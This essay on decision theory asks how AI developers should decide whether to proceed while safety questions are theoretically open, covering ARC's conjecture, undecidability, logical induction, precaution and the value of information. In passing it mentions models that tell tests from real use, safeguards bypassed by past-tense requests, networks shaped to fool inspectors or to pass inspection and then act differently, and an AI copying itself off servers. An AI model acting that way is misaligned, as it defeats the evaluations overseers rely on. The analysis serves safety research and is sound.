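# Deciding whether to proceed while a safety question remains theoretically open

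## The decision, and the ways a safety question can be open

Deciding whether to proceed while a safety question is open is a problem in decision theory and risk management. A developer wants to build, test or release something whose safety depends on a property that no one has proved and that, in some cases, no one has stated exactly. The developer can proceed, wait in the hope of learning more, or stop for good. Physicists were in this position before the first atomic test in 1945, and engineers accept it whenever they deploy a cipher whose security rests on an unproved conjecture.

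Much of the current argument concerns companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The safety question for these companies is often about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. They already go ahead with safety questions unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to shape, records that several developers released new models with added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues call the policymakers' version of this problem an evidence dilemma, in which early action may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

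What could count as conclusive evidence depends on why the question is open.

### Unknowns that tests can narrow

Often the developer faces empirical uncertainty, which observation or testing can reduce. For example, the developer may not know how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. Suppose testers randomly sample 3,000 conversations of the kind the chatbot will have in real use and find no dangerous advice. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand. Ten times as many conversations with no dangerous advice would lower that bound to one in ten thousand. The testing may be slow and expensive, but the developer knows what to do next and roughly what it will cost.

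A question is theoretically open when more data of the usual kind will not settle it, because a proof, a definition or an explanatory theory is missing. Each gap requires different work.

### A conjecture without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, has stated one of its central beliefs as a mathematical conjecture. The conjecture starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes this precise for reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output.

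A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has 2²ⁿ inputs whose last n bits are all zero. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output whose last n bits are also all zero. The chance that none of them does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 5, a circuit of only 15 bits, is about one in a hundred trillion. So if someone produces a circuit where none of them does, luck is a poor explanation, and we would expect to find some structure in the circuit that explains it.

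ARC conjectures that there is a fast checker that takes a circuit and a short hint about its structure. Every circuit with the property would have some hint that makes the checker accept it, but 99% of random circuits would have none.

A trained neural network is also a kind of outrageous coincidence, since it performs far better than one with random settings would. If surprising behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can use, researchers might work out from a network's internals how often it will do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen. ARC would want to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith in the approach and change direction.

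Running more circuits on a computer will not settle the conjecture, because it covers circuits of every size, and as of late 2026 no proof or refutation is known. Philosophers use the term "logical uncertainty" for cases where accepted premises already determine whether a statement is true, but people do not know the answer. This case may be worse. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it, so a developer who waits for a proof could be waiting for one that does not exist.

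### A property without an agreed definition

The meaning of alignment is itself unsettled. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines it in terms of human intentions, values or norms, which can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These are different targets. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and cites work in which improving alignment in one sense made it worse in another.

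Whether an AI system counts as aligned can also depend on when it is judged. Großmann imagines a system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone who judges by consequences would then have to call the same system misaligned.

A theorem about alignment depends on how alignment is defined. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi treats it as a group of agents, including humans, reaching approximate agreement on a list of objectives with high probability. Nayebi proves that once either the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power removes the overhead of reaching that agreement. A developer who means something else by alignment, such as that the system never tries to copy itself off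 the company's servers, learns little from this theorem about agreement.

Großmann concludes that the whole search for a solution to alignment is misguided, a broader claim than most decisions require. A particular release may depend on a narrow target, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, and Großmann grants that developers can specify such targets and sometimes meet them. If the release depends on alignment in the broad sense, more testing does not help, because nobody can state what result would count as a pass. Someone has to choose a definition, which is partly a moral choice.

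### Test results without a theory of where they apply

A safety question can stay open even when a developer has an exact definition and plenty of data, because no one has a theory for predicting how a language model that behaved well in the laboratory will behave with millions of users. Naval architects do have such a theory for ships. They tow a small model of a ship through a tank and trust the results at full size because they know from fluid mechanics how resistance changes with scale.

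The clean conversations in the chatbot example put a limit on the failure rate only because testers drew them from the conversations the chatbot would have in use. If tests don't represent real use, three million clean results could leave the actual failure rate almost as uncertain as before. Tests may fail to represent real use because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish the two, and researchers have got past some safeguards merely by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

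The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by refusing to infer untested behaviour from tests. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer explains that its methods should never assume that behaviour nobody has seen resembles behaviour they have seen. ARC aims to calculate what a network will do from its internal settings, or weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a first success, a method that estimates the average output of certain simple networks with less computation than running many inputs through them. However, these networks have random weights, as networks do before training, and the missing theory would have to cover trained networks.

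Many practical questions are part empirical and part theoretical. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. The error rate is the empirical part, and the researchers measured it. But nobody has a theory that explains why a friendlier tone would reduce accuracy, or that predicts which other harmless-looking changes would do the same without affecting benchmark scores. A developer who measures this model's errors before release therefore still cannot predict what the next adjustment will do.

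### What a proof would cover

Unlike any amount of testing, a proof covers every case within its terms, including the one input in a trillion that testers would never try. But those terms describe a mathematical model, such as a circuit, a network whose inputs follow a stated distribution, or a computer whose memory never fails. Whether the real system fits that model is still an empirical question.

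Winer accepts this for ARC's own programme. How often people ask for homework help or relationship advice can't be calculated from a model's weights, so ARC would learn about the inputs by sampling and use calculation only for the network. Winer argues that training may have shaped the network to fool the people who inspect it, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. This argument is weaker when other AI systems write the inputs.

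A proof can also stop fitting the world after it is finished. Großmann describes a drug company that uses an AI system to improve how a protein binds to its target. Based on current knowledge, the work is harmless. If a new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, the same help becomes useful to someone building a weapon. A proof of harmlessness written before the pathogen appeared would still be logically valid, but it would no longer describe the world accurately.

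### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers go further and argue that a proof of safety is impossible in principle. The theorems they rely on are correct but too narrow to support this conclusion.

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the reasoning to harm. If a checker could determine whether running any given program would harm humans, it could also be used to determine whether any program T halts. One would write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts,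 so checking it for harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, by assuming that such a machine could run any program with the state of the world as its input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) has the same basis, and derives from Rice's theorem that alignment is undecidable for any AI system able to run arbitrary programs.

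In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) accept the mathematics but argue that a result about arbitrary programs need not hold for a particular one. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof, for example, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They add that engineers could build an AI system so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues agree that many individual programs remain predictable despite the halting result, but they deny that a machine capable of helping with epidemics or poverty could be restricted enough for existing verification techniques to work. The two groups disagree about what future AI systems will have to be like, which computability theory cannot settle.

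Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with busy beavers, which have since become evidence for the other side. A busy beaver is the Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that writes the most symbols, or in another version runs the longest, among all those that have a given number of internal states and eventually halt. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) established whether each of the 181,385,789 machines they needed to consider halts. Programs that handle large families of machines settled nearly all of them, and the last 13 needed individual proofs. The longest run before halting is 47,176,870 steps. The team checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies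 proofs, so accepting the result also requires trusting Coq.

This is only partly encouraging. Some six-state machines already behave in ways that seem to depend on hard unsolved mathematics, and a frontier model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. For an ordinary network of fixed size, the obstacle is computing time. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on the worst cases. A system that engineers designed for verification need not be one of those cases.

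### The standard example

A developer with no proof that the property holds still has a credence that it does, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The decision also depends on the stakes. The usual way to combine credence and stakes is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

In the standard example the developer gains 10 if the property holds and loses 100 if it fails. Stopping yields 0. The figures are illustrative and estimate no real project. With a credence of 0.9, proceeding is worth

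0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = 9 − 10 = −1.

Stopping is therefore better, even though the developer thinks the odds are nine to one that all will be well. Waiting has no figure yet, because its worth depends on what the developer could learn in the meantime. The break-even credence p is the one at which proceeding is worth exactly nothing:

10p − 100(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/11, or about 0.909.

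The credence the developer needs here depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A loss of 1,000 instead of 100 would raise it to about 0.990, and a loss of 50 would lower it to about 0.833.

Even a proof may not change the decision. Suppose someone proves that the property holds in a mathematical model, and the developer's credence that the model fits the real system is 0.9. If the developer assumes the system is unsafe whenever the model doesn't fit, the credence that the real system is safe is again 0.9, and proceeding is still worth −1. At a credence of 0.95, proceeding would be worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

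The developer in the standard example falls short of the break-even point by less than one hundredth. When the doubt is about a failure rate, testers can often close a gap that small by running more trials. But two well-informed people can disagree by far more than a hundredth about how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true, with no experiment that would settle the disagreement.

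## Giving a probability to an unproved claim, and deciding without one

Standard probability theory does not allow a credence of 0.9 in a provable conjecture. If statement A logically implies statement B, the theory requires a person to be at least as confident of B as of A. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so someone who is certain of the axioms must give probability 1 to every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet, and probability 0 to every statement the axioms refute. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

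The trouble appears even with small numbers, as with the claim that 8,633 is prime. There are 110 primes between 8,000 and 9,000, so before doing any arithmetic a person might reasonably put the chance at 11%. Suppose the person then divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and gets a remainder each time. Only about 208 numbers in that range pass this test, so the chance rises to about 53%. If dividing by every other prime up to 83 also leaves a remainder, only 112 candidates remain, 110 of them prime, and the chance rises to 98%. But the claim is false, because the next prime, 89, divides 8,633 exactly (89 × 97 = 8,633).

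None of these estimates was careless, but a coherent agent would have given the claim probability 0 from the start, because the rules of multiplication already imply that it is false. Such an agent can give a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only to statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. ARC suspects that its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is one of these, but a developer who doesn't know whether it is true can't assume that this exception applies.

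### Credences that change through thought alone

The statistician I. J. Good, who had recognised the problem by 1950, argued that a person can reasonably change a probability just by thinking for longer. Good called this a dynamic probability and applied the idea to computer chess. The rules and the position on the board already determine whether White can force a win, yet a program's estimate of the probability that White can do so should change as it searches more moves ahead. The climb from 11% to 98% and the fall to zero are changes of the same kind.

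Good's proposal conflicts with the usual defence of coherence, the Dutch book argument, which concerns sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who is 98% sure that 8,633 is prime should be willing to pay 98 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. Since 8,633 is not prime in any logically possible situation, the buyer is certain to lose the 98 cents.

Ian Hacking answered this argument in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. Before anyone tries dividing by 89, the buyer cannot rule out that the number is prime, so the loss is not certain from the buyer's point of view. A seller who also hasn't tried 89 doesn't know which side of the bet to take.

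In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman makes the limits on reasoning explicit by requiring credences to be coherent only across a limited set of sentences and the proofs that use only those sentences. Suppose a number is divisible by 89 but by no smaller prime. If the set covers division by primes up to 83, a credence of 0.98 that the number is prime leads to no contradiction. Adding division by 89 forces the credence to 0.

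These repairs allow a developer to be 90% sure of an open conjecture and a colleague to be only 20% sure, as long as the colleague gives its negation 80%. For 8,633, the count of nearby primes suggests a sensible probability, but most conjectures have no comparable set of similar cases. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and concludes that some subjectivity would remain. MacFie connects this to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of semi-rigorous proofs. Zeilberger imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true with probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost $10 billion. If MacFie is right, that probability would still depend partly on who assigned it.

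### Logical induction

The most developed theory of such credences is logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a standard for reasoners with limited computing power, and treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.9. Each day the reasoner posts prices, traders buy and sell at those prices, and a slow theorem-proving process adds to the list of proved statements.

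The criterion is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit from the posted prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks another 50 cents each day. After that, each 50-cent share pays $1, so the profit grows without limit while the amount at risk stays limited. A reasoner who meets the criterion must therefore eventually raise the price.

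Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day it combines a growing collection of trading strategies, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change.

Several long-run guarantees follow from the criterion:

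- The price of every statement settles down, at 1 for theorems and at 0 for statements that the axioms refute.
- If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the reasoner eventually becomes confident of the nth theorem by day n, even when its proof would take far longer to find.
- If nobody can efficiently predict very distant digits of π, the price of the claim that a given one is a 7 approaches 10 cents while the reasoner waits for the calculation.
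- If exactly one of three statements in each of a long series of triplets is true, the three prices come to add up to about $1, even before the reasoner can tell which one is true.

None of this gives a developer a reliable probability for a particular conjecture by a release date. The criterion only rules out unlimited profit, and a single day of bad prices loses the reasoner only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the reasoner would still meet the standard. Developers also can't calculate how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay close to 1. Such a formula would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible for the same reason that the halting problem is unsolvable.

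Waiting may not produce certainty. If a conjecture is true but the axioms cannot prove it, the probability that logical induction assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm also has no way to focus on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it is far too slow to use. Ten years on, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. Its example is a program that estimates, before it has found a proof, whether another program will cooperate.

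The useful guarantees for methods that assign probabilities to unproved claims mostly apply to long sequences of similar claims, where early mistakes have less and less effect on the overall result. Estimating a chatbot's failure rate has the same advantage, since each conversation is one of many. The conjecture behind a safety argument usually lacks this advantage because it is one of a kind.

### What counts as evidence for a conjecture

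People judge how probable a conjecture is from evidence, and mathematicians do this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* quotes the philosopher James Franklin's observation that mathematicians must judge which conjectures are worth investigating to decide how to spend their time. In *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (2020), Franklin treats such evidence as a matter of probability and weighs the case for and against the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved claim about the distribution of primes.

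The simplest evidence for an unproved claim is a long list of verified cases. For example, computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸. But these cases all come from the very beginning of an infinite list, and small numbers can be unrepresentative. The logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, is slightly too high in every case anyone has computed. Yet in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often. Later mathematicians showed that this first happens somewhere below 10³¹⁷, but nobody has found a specific example.

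Random sampling avoids this bias when the domain is finite, but it only puts an upper bound on the proportion of exceptions. That is much weaker evidence if safety requires that no input triggers some behaviour, because a single exception would make the claim false.

Partial results also raise confidence, by an amount that is hard to judge. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. The twin prime conjecture requires infinitely many pairs exactly 2 apart. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture, and ask how much of a rise Zhang's theorem would justify. Other mathematicians soon cut the gap to 246. Specialists know, however, that an obstacle called the parity problem stops these methods from reaching 2 without a new idea, so the conjecture is less close to proof than it looks. The same caution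 applies to ARC's method for networks with random weights. It shows that the approach can work in at least one setting, but extending it to trained networks may be the hard part.

A history of failed attacks is weaker evidence still, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture showed in July 2026. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position given by polynomials in its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which such a map stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around each point. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), the conjecture was that if this factor is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This would mean that the first map never sends two different points to the same place.

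Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the problem in 1939, and leading mathematicians spent decades trying to prove it. According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news report, the mathematician Akhil Mathew asked a colleague, Levent Alpöge of Harvard and Anthropic, whether one could find a counterexample instead. Alpöge gave the task to Anthropic's model Claude Fable during the football World Cup final and announced the answer the next day. The model's map is short enough to write in a few lines. Let u = 1 + xy and w = u²z + (3u + 1)y². The map then sends (x, y, z) to the point

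(uw, y + 3xw, x(5 − 3u − x²z)).

The volume factor is −2 everywhere, and the minus sign means the map also reverses orientation, as a mirror does. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand.

Years of failed proofs are to be expected both when a conjecture is false and when it is true but hard to prove. Failed searches for a counterexample are better evidence, but only to the extent that people searched hard and in the right places. Someone testing whether 8,633 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn will fail 23 times before the 24th division succeeds. They at least know how many divisions are left, because a composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. Nobody has a complete list of places to look for a counterexample to an open conjecture, and when a new kind of searcher arrives, the failures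 of earlier ones should count for less. A probability based on human effort up to 2025 needs revising now that models can join the search, and if they also fail to find a counterexample, the conjecture deserves more confidence than before.

Developers who can't judge this evidence may turn to experts. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled colleagues on whether P differs from NP, which is roughly the question of whether some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly. The share who thought so rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. But 88% agreement is different from a credence of 0.88, because each respondent in the majority might be almost certain or only just persuaded. The respondents have also read many of the same papers, so a hundred opinions may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence. ARC's conjecture is so specialised that the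 people who know it best include those whose research programme depends on it.

### When no single number is defensible

Suppose the developer in the standard example weighs all this and considers any credence from 0.8 to 0.97 reasonable. At credence p, the expected value of proceeding is 110p − 100, which is −12 at 0.8, +6.7 at 0.97, and zero at about 0.909. To use expected value, the developer must pick one credence. The source of the doubt then doesn't affect the calculation, so a credence of 0.95 favours proceeding whether it concerns an open theorem or an unmeasured failure rate.

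Decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" for this doubt about the probabilities themselves. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance in the second urn. One response is to represent these people's belief as a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. They then need a rule for making decisions with that set.

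### Choosing by the worst case

Under maximin, the simplest such rule, a person ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is −100 and stopping always yields 0, so the developer stops. The developer would still stop with a credence of 0.999999, or a gain of 10,000 instead of 10. Applied everywhere, maximin would forbid most useful activities, since almost anything can end badly.

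The maximin rule distinguishes theorems from rates. No finite number of clean trials can show that a failure will never happen, so a maximin developer never proceeds on the basis of testing alone. A proof can justify proceeding, but only if the developer is also certain that the real system fits the proof's mathematical model. Otherwise the −100 outcome remains possible.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). One calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that people follow this rule if their preferences meet certain conditions. The most distinctive condition is a liking for hedges. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, for example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an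 even chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours.

With credences from 0.8 to 0.97, proceeding scores −12 and stopping scores 0, so the developer stops. If the range were 0.92 to 0.97, proceeding would score 1.2 and the developer would go ahead. Only the lower end of the range affects the score, so evidence that raises the top from 0.97 to 0.999 would not change the decision.

When the doubt concerns a failure rate, testers can raise the lower end of the probability range by running more representative trials, and statisticians have agreed methods for calculating by how much. For an open theorem, there is no agreed way to set the lower end, so the decision can depend on whether a cautious colleague insists on including 0.8 or another persuades the group that nothing below 0.92 is reasonable. The problem of logical omniscience also returns, because each probability in Gilboa and Schmeidler's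 set is an ordinary coherent one and must equal 1 if the property is a theorem. A range such as 0.8 to 0.97 makes sense only with something like Hacking's repair, which includes every possibility the developer cannot yet rule out.

### The precautionary principle

Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, which says to guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a mild version, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Stronger versions require a developer to wait until someone has shown that an activity is safe.

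Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends a restricted version of the precautionary principle. It borrows the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers should follow this rule only if they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic, which rules out disasters that are merely imaginable.

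The numbers in the standard example don't settle whether these conditions hold. If the gain of 10 is a slightly better product and the loss of 100 is a disaster, Gardiner's rule supports stopping. If the gain is a treatment for people who will otherwise die, the developer cares about it a great deal and the rule no longer applies. The rule also requires that the probabilities be unreliable. Good testing can supply a reliable failure rate, after which the developer has no reason to fall back on the worst case, whereas an open conjecture may leave the probabilities unreliable for decades. Even then, the developer must decide whether the conjecture's failure is realistic, and that requires at least a rough credence in it.

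Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) contains the best-known objection to strong versions of the principle. Sunstein argues that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky choices can forbid all of them. A regulator who delays a new medicine protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. The standard example avoids this problem only because stopping yields 0 by assumption. If stopping could also lead to a loss of 100, because an epidemic arrives that the system would have helped to contain, strong precaution would forbid both options and maximin would rank them equally. Sunstein does accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

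Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a usable version of the principle must be consistent, meaning that it must not forbid the precaution it recommends. To apply this test, the developer states how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before precaution is due. Suppose precaution is due whenever there is a plausible account of how an option would lead to a loss of 100. If both releasing the system and withholding it meet that standard, the developer can't use it to justify withholding. The developer could require stronger evidence, which might exist for only one of the two dangers, or look for a third option, such as releasing the system to a few hospitals, where neither danger meets the standard. Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, Steel recommends choosing the least costly.

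This standard fits many disputes about measurable risks, where near misses and small failures can show how a larger failure would happen. It is harder to apply to an open conjecture, because the absence of a proof doesn't explain how harm would occur. If the developer can explain how a network might learn to pass inspection and then behave differently in use, precaution may be warranted even though the conjecture remains open. But the standard gives no reason to stop if the only concern anyone can raise is that the conjecture is unproved.

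## What waiting is worth: tests compared with proofs

In the standard example, a credence of 0.9 is slightly too low to justify proceeding, but the developer doesn't have to stop permanently. Waiting makes sense if the developer might learn something that changes the decision. The value of information is how much learning something before deciding raises the expected value of the decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate it for statistical samples in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard applied it to business decisions, such as how much to bid for a contract, in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

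### Perfect and imperfect information

Howard imagined a clairvoyant, who in this case could tell the developer for certain whether the property holds. With probability 0.9 the answer will be yes, and the developer will proceed and gain 10. Otherwise the developer will stop and get 0. Before hearing the answer, the developer can expect

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Without the clairvoyant, the developer's best option is to stop, which is worth 0, so perfect information is worth 9. No test or proof of the property can be worth more than that to this developer.

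The value of perfect information depends on the credence p. A developer who would otherwise stop gains 10p, because the information allows some safe projects to go ahead. A developer who would otherwise proceed gains 100(1 − p), because the information prevents some disasters. The value is highest, at about 9.1, at the break-even credence of 10/11, where the developer is indifferent between stopping and proceeding. It falls to 5 at a credence of 0.5 and to 1 at a credence of 0.99.

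Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches half of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. The system is safe and passes with probability 0.9, is unsafe and passes with probability 0.05, and is unsafe and fails with probability 0.05. A pass raises the credence to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, which is high enough to proceed. The developer can therefore expect

0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4,

so the test is worth 4. If it caught only one unsafe system in ten, the same sum would give 9 − 9 = 0. A weaker test than that is worthless at any price, because the developer would stop even after a pass.

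### What more trials buy

Suppose the developer knows that an unsafe system fails once in a thousand uses and that a safe one never fails. An unsafe system passes n trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. A hundred trials would catch only 9.5% of unsafe systems, so on their own they are worth nothing. With 693 trials, the developer catches half of them and the testing is worth 4. With 3,000 it is worth 8.5, and another 7,000 would add only 0.5. The developer can compare the value of each batch with its price before paying for it.

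The 3/n rule of thumb comes from the same calculation. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nr) when r is small. That probability is 5% when nr is about 3. So if the rate were above 3/n, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

This rule makes testing impractical for very low failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show this by the 3/n rule, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If the software fails during the test and engineers fix it, they have a new program and must start counting again.

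Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between bugs, but at such low failure rates they still require far too much testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails in one hour out of a thousand, and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. A few months of testing can confirm the rate for each version. But the joint rate depends entirely on independence, and checking independence directly would mean waiting for those one-in-a-billion failures. In experiments that Butler and Finelli cite, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

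The word "representative" can hide a similar assumption. Suppose half of unsafe systems would behave perfectly in any test the developer can devise and fail only in real use. The test would then catch at most half of them, and its value would not exceed 4 even after a billion trials. To get the remaining 5, someone would have to explain when behaviour in tests carries over to real use, as fluid mechanics does for model ships. The one-half figure is a guess, since testing doesn't reveal these failures.

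### Good's theorem and logical evidence

A proof could supply what testing cannot, so a developer might expect the search for one to be worthwhile whenever it is free. In 1967, I. J. Good, who proposed dynamic probability, proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, which seems to justify that expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

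The argument is short. Whatever the developer learns, they can still do what they would have done without learning it. If the result makes another option look better, they switch and expect to gain. If it doesn't, they lose nothing. Averaging over all possible results gives

average of (best expected value after each result) ≥ best expected value now.

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is plainly false without some conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists. The developer's actions must not change how likely the property is to hold. The developer must also expect to make later choices by its current standards, and must have a single set of probabilities that add up properly even over infinitely many possibilities.

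Mathematics meets the first condition unusually well, since looking for a proof cannot make a theorem false. But the search could still leave people worse off if it produced a proof technique that also helped someone build more powerful systems. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can have this effect once others respond to it.

The requirement about probabilities is harder to meet. A logically omniscient agent already gives every theorem probability 1, so it learns nothing from a proof, and the proof has no value. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) illustrates the problem with a secret worth $1,000,000 behind a combination lock. The first 20 digits of the combination reveal nothing about the secret itself, so a standard calculation gives them no value. But they leave the agent with less to compute, so they have a positive value once the calculation accounts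 for this work. A faster computer or a better algorithm then has a positive value too.

A developer with limited reasoning power can use Good's argument as long as today's credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later. Suppose instead that a team at 0.9 knows a year of free discussion will raise its credence to 0.95, whatever the arguments turn out to be, and that it will then proceed. Judged by today's credence, the discussion has replaced an option worth 0 with one worth −1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices in logical induction avoid such predictable drift in the long run. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes Good's result as a Bayesian agent's trust in a better-informed version of itself, and connects it to the hope that agents who are not logically omniscient could similarly trust smarter versions of themselves.

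Imprecise credences cause a different failure, which Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld demonstrated in 2008. Suppose a developer has a credence of exactly 0.92 in the property, so that proceeding is worth 1.2. The developer knows almost nothing about a second, unrelated conjecture and allows it any credence from 0.01 to 0.99. A colleague then reveals whether the two statements have the same truth value. If they do, the lowest reasonable credence in the property drops to about 0.10, because the second conjecture may be very unlikely. If they differ, it drops just as far, because the second conjecture may be very likely. A developer who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule will stop whatever the colleague says, so the value of the option falls from 1.2 to 0, and the developer would accept a loss to avoid receiving this free information.

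### A year spent looking for a proof

With a single credence of 0.9, the developer can value a proof search in the same way as a test. Suppose that if the property holds, mathematicians have a 0.1 chance of proving it within a year, and if it fails, they have a 0.4 chance of refuting it. There are three possible results:

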